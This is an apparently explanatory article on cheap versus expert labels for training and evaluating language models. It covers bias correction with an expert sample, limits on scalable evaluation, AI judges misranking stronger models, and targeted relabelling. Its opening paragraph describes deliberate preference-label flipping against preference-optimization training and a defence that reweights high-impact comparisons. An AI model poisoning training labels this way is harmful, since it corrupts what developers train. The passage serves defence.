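The hardest case is a person who reverses labels on purpose. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence for models trained directly on comparisons. In the simplified models they analyse, reversing a label changes the training update by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. The developer can therefore work out in advance which comparisons would do the most damage if reversed, and drop them or give them less weight. This helps most when the attacker has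 chosen those comparisons. But those comparisons also have the most influence when their labels are correct, so dropping them distorts training if there was no attack.

### Subtracting the bias of cheap labels

A developer who does not know what kind of errors the cheap raters make can still measure how much those errors shift an average overall. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are correct. Cheap raters judge 10,000 answers and approve 70%. An expert and the cheap raters both judge another 200, chosen at random. The cheap raters approve 142 of these and the expert 120, so the cheap raters are too generous by 11 percentage points. Subtracting 11 points from 70% gives an estimate of 59%.

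Written as a formula, this is

estimate = average cheap label in the large sample + average of (expert label − cheap label) in the small sample

On average the estimate is correct, whatever the cheap raters' biases, as long as both samples are random and the expert is right. Its variance is

variance of cheap labels / N + variance of (expert label − cheap label) / n

where N is the size of the large sample and n the size of the small one. More cheap labels shrink only the first part. Suppose the expert rejected 28 of the answers that the cheap raters approved, and approved 6 that they rejected. The standard error is then 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the expert's 200 labels alone. To be as precise without the cheap labels, the developer would need about 296 expert labels. Giving the cheap labels about 69% of their full weight is better still, and raises this to about 340.

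On the same 200 answers, the cheap raters approved 95% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses rates like these in its estimate for AI judges, and lets the rates differ between kinds of output. In the simplest version of this idea, if the raters approve 70% of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (70% − 35%) / (95% − 35%), or about 58%.

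Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much expert labelling the inaccurate labels can save. If ρ is the correlation between the inaccurate labels and the expert's, an unbiased method that treats all cases alike can make n expert labels equivalent to at most n / (1 − ρ²), however many inaccurate labels it uses. In the example, ρ² is 0.42, so the limit is about 345 expert labels.

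They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the cheap rater agrees with the expert no more often than the model is right. The cheap labels can then at most double the value of the expert's labels. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, this limit applies to a rater who agrees with the expert on 85% of its answers. A rater who approved every answer would agree on 90%.

In tests with AI judges, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. The theorem also applies to human raters. It allows larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task, so that a rater makes far fewer mistakes than the model. If the rater makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four.

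Developers who skip the expert sample can misrank strong models. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a broad test of knowledge, to grade the ten best models on that test, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. When a model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake, so improvements beyond the judge's ability lower the score. The bias therefore differs between models, and a developer has to measure it for each one, and probably again as training changes a model's answers.

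### Choosing what to ask

An expert sample corrects the average but not the individual labels that a model learns from. To improve those, a developer can send people the cases where the cheap labels are most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLTHF* with preference labels from an AI model. They trained a reward model on the AI's labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores agreed with each label. They kept the labels with the strongest agreement, reversed those with the strongest disagreement, and sent people some of the doubtful pairs in between. Then they trained a new reward model on the updated labels and repeated the process.

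On two public datasets, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. The method depends on the AI being right about most easy pairs. If the AI consistently labelled longer answers as better, the reward model would learn the same bias and agree with the mistaken labels, so people might never see them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a few of the pairs the two models agree on, fewer than 0.1% of the total. A sample that small could miss a bias that affects only one kind of question.

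Doubt can come from conflicting evidence or from a lack of evidence. In the simulations by Sheng and colleagues, buying more labels for the examples with the most mixed votes wasted money on questions that were already settled. The robot arm in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* instead asked about a move when it had little evidence either way. It estimated the amount of evidence, e, that the move was good or bad, and calculated its confidence as e / (e + 2). Many conflicting marks could therefore raise its confidence enough that it stopped asking about the move. Even so, asking selectively gave the arm a much better first policy than asking about every move.

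Targeting also helped in a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which a language model learned from the majority vote of its own answers. Such training can collapse when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this when the researchers chose problems by how useful their labels were likely to be, but not when they chose at random.

A developer who targets labels at doubtful cases still needs a random sample to measure bias. People will find many more mistakes in doubtful cases than in typical ones, so subtracting their error rate from the overall average would correct it by far too much.
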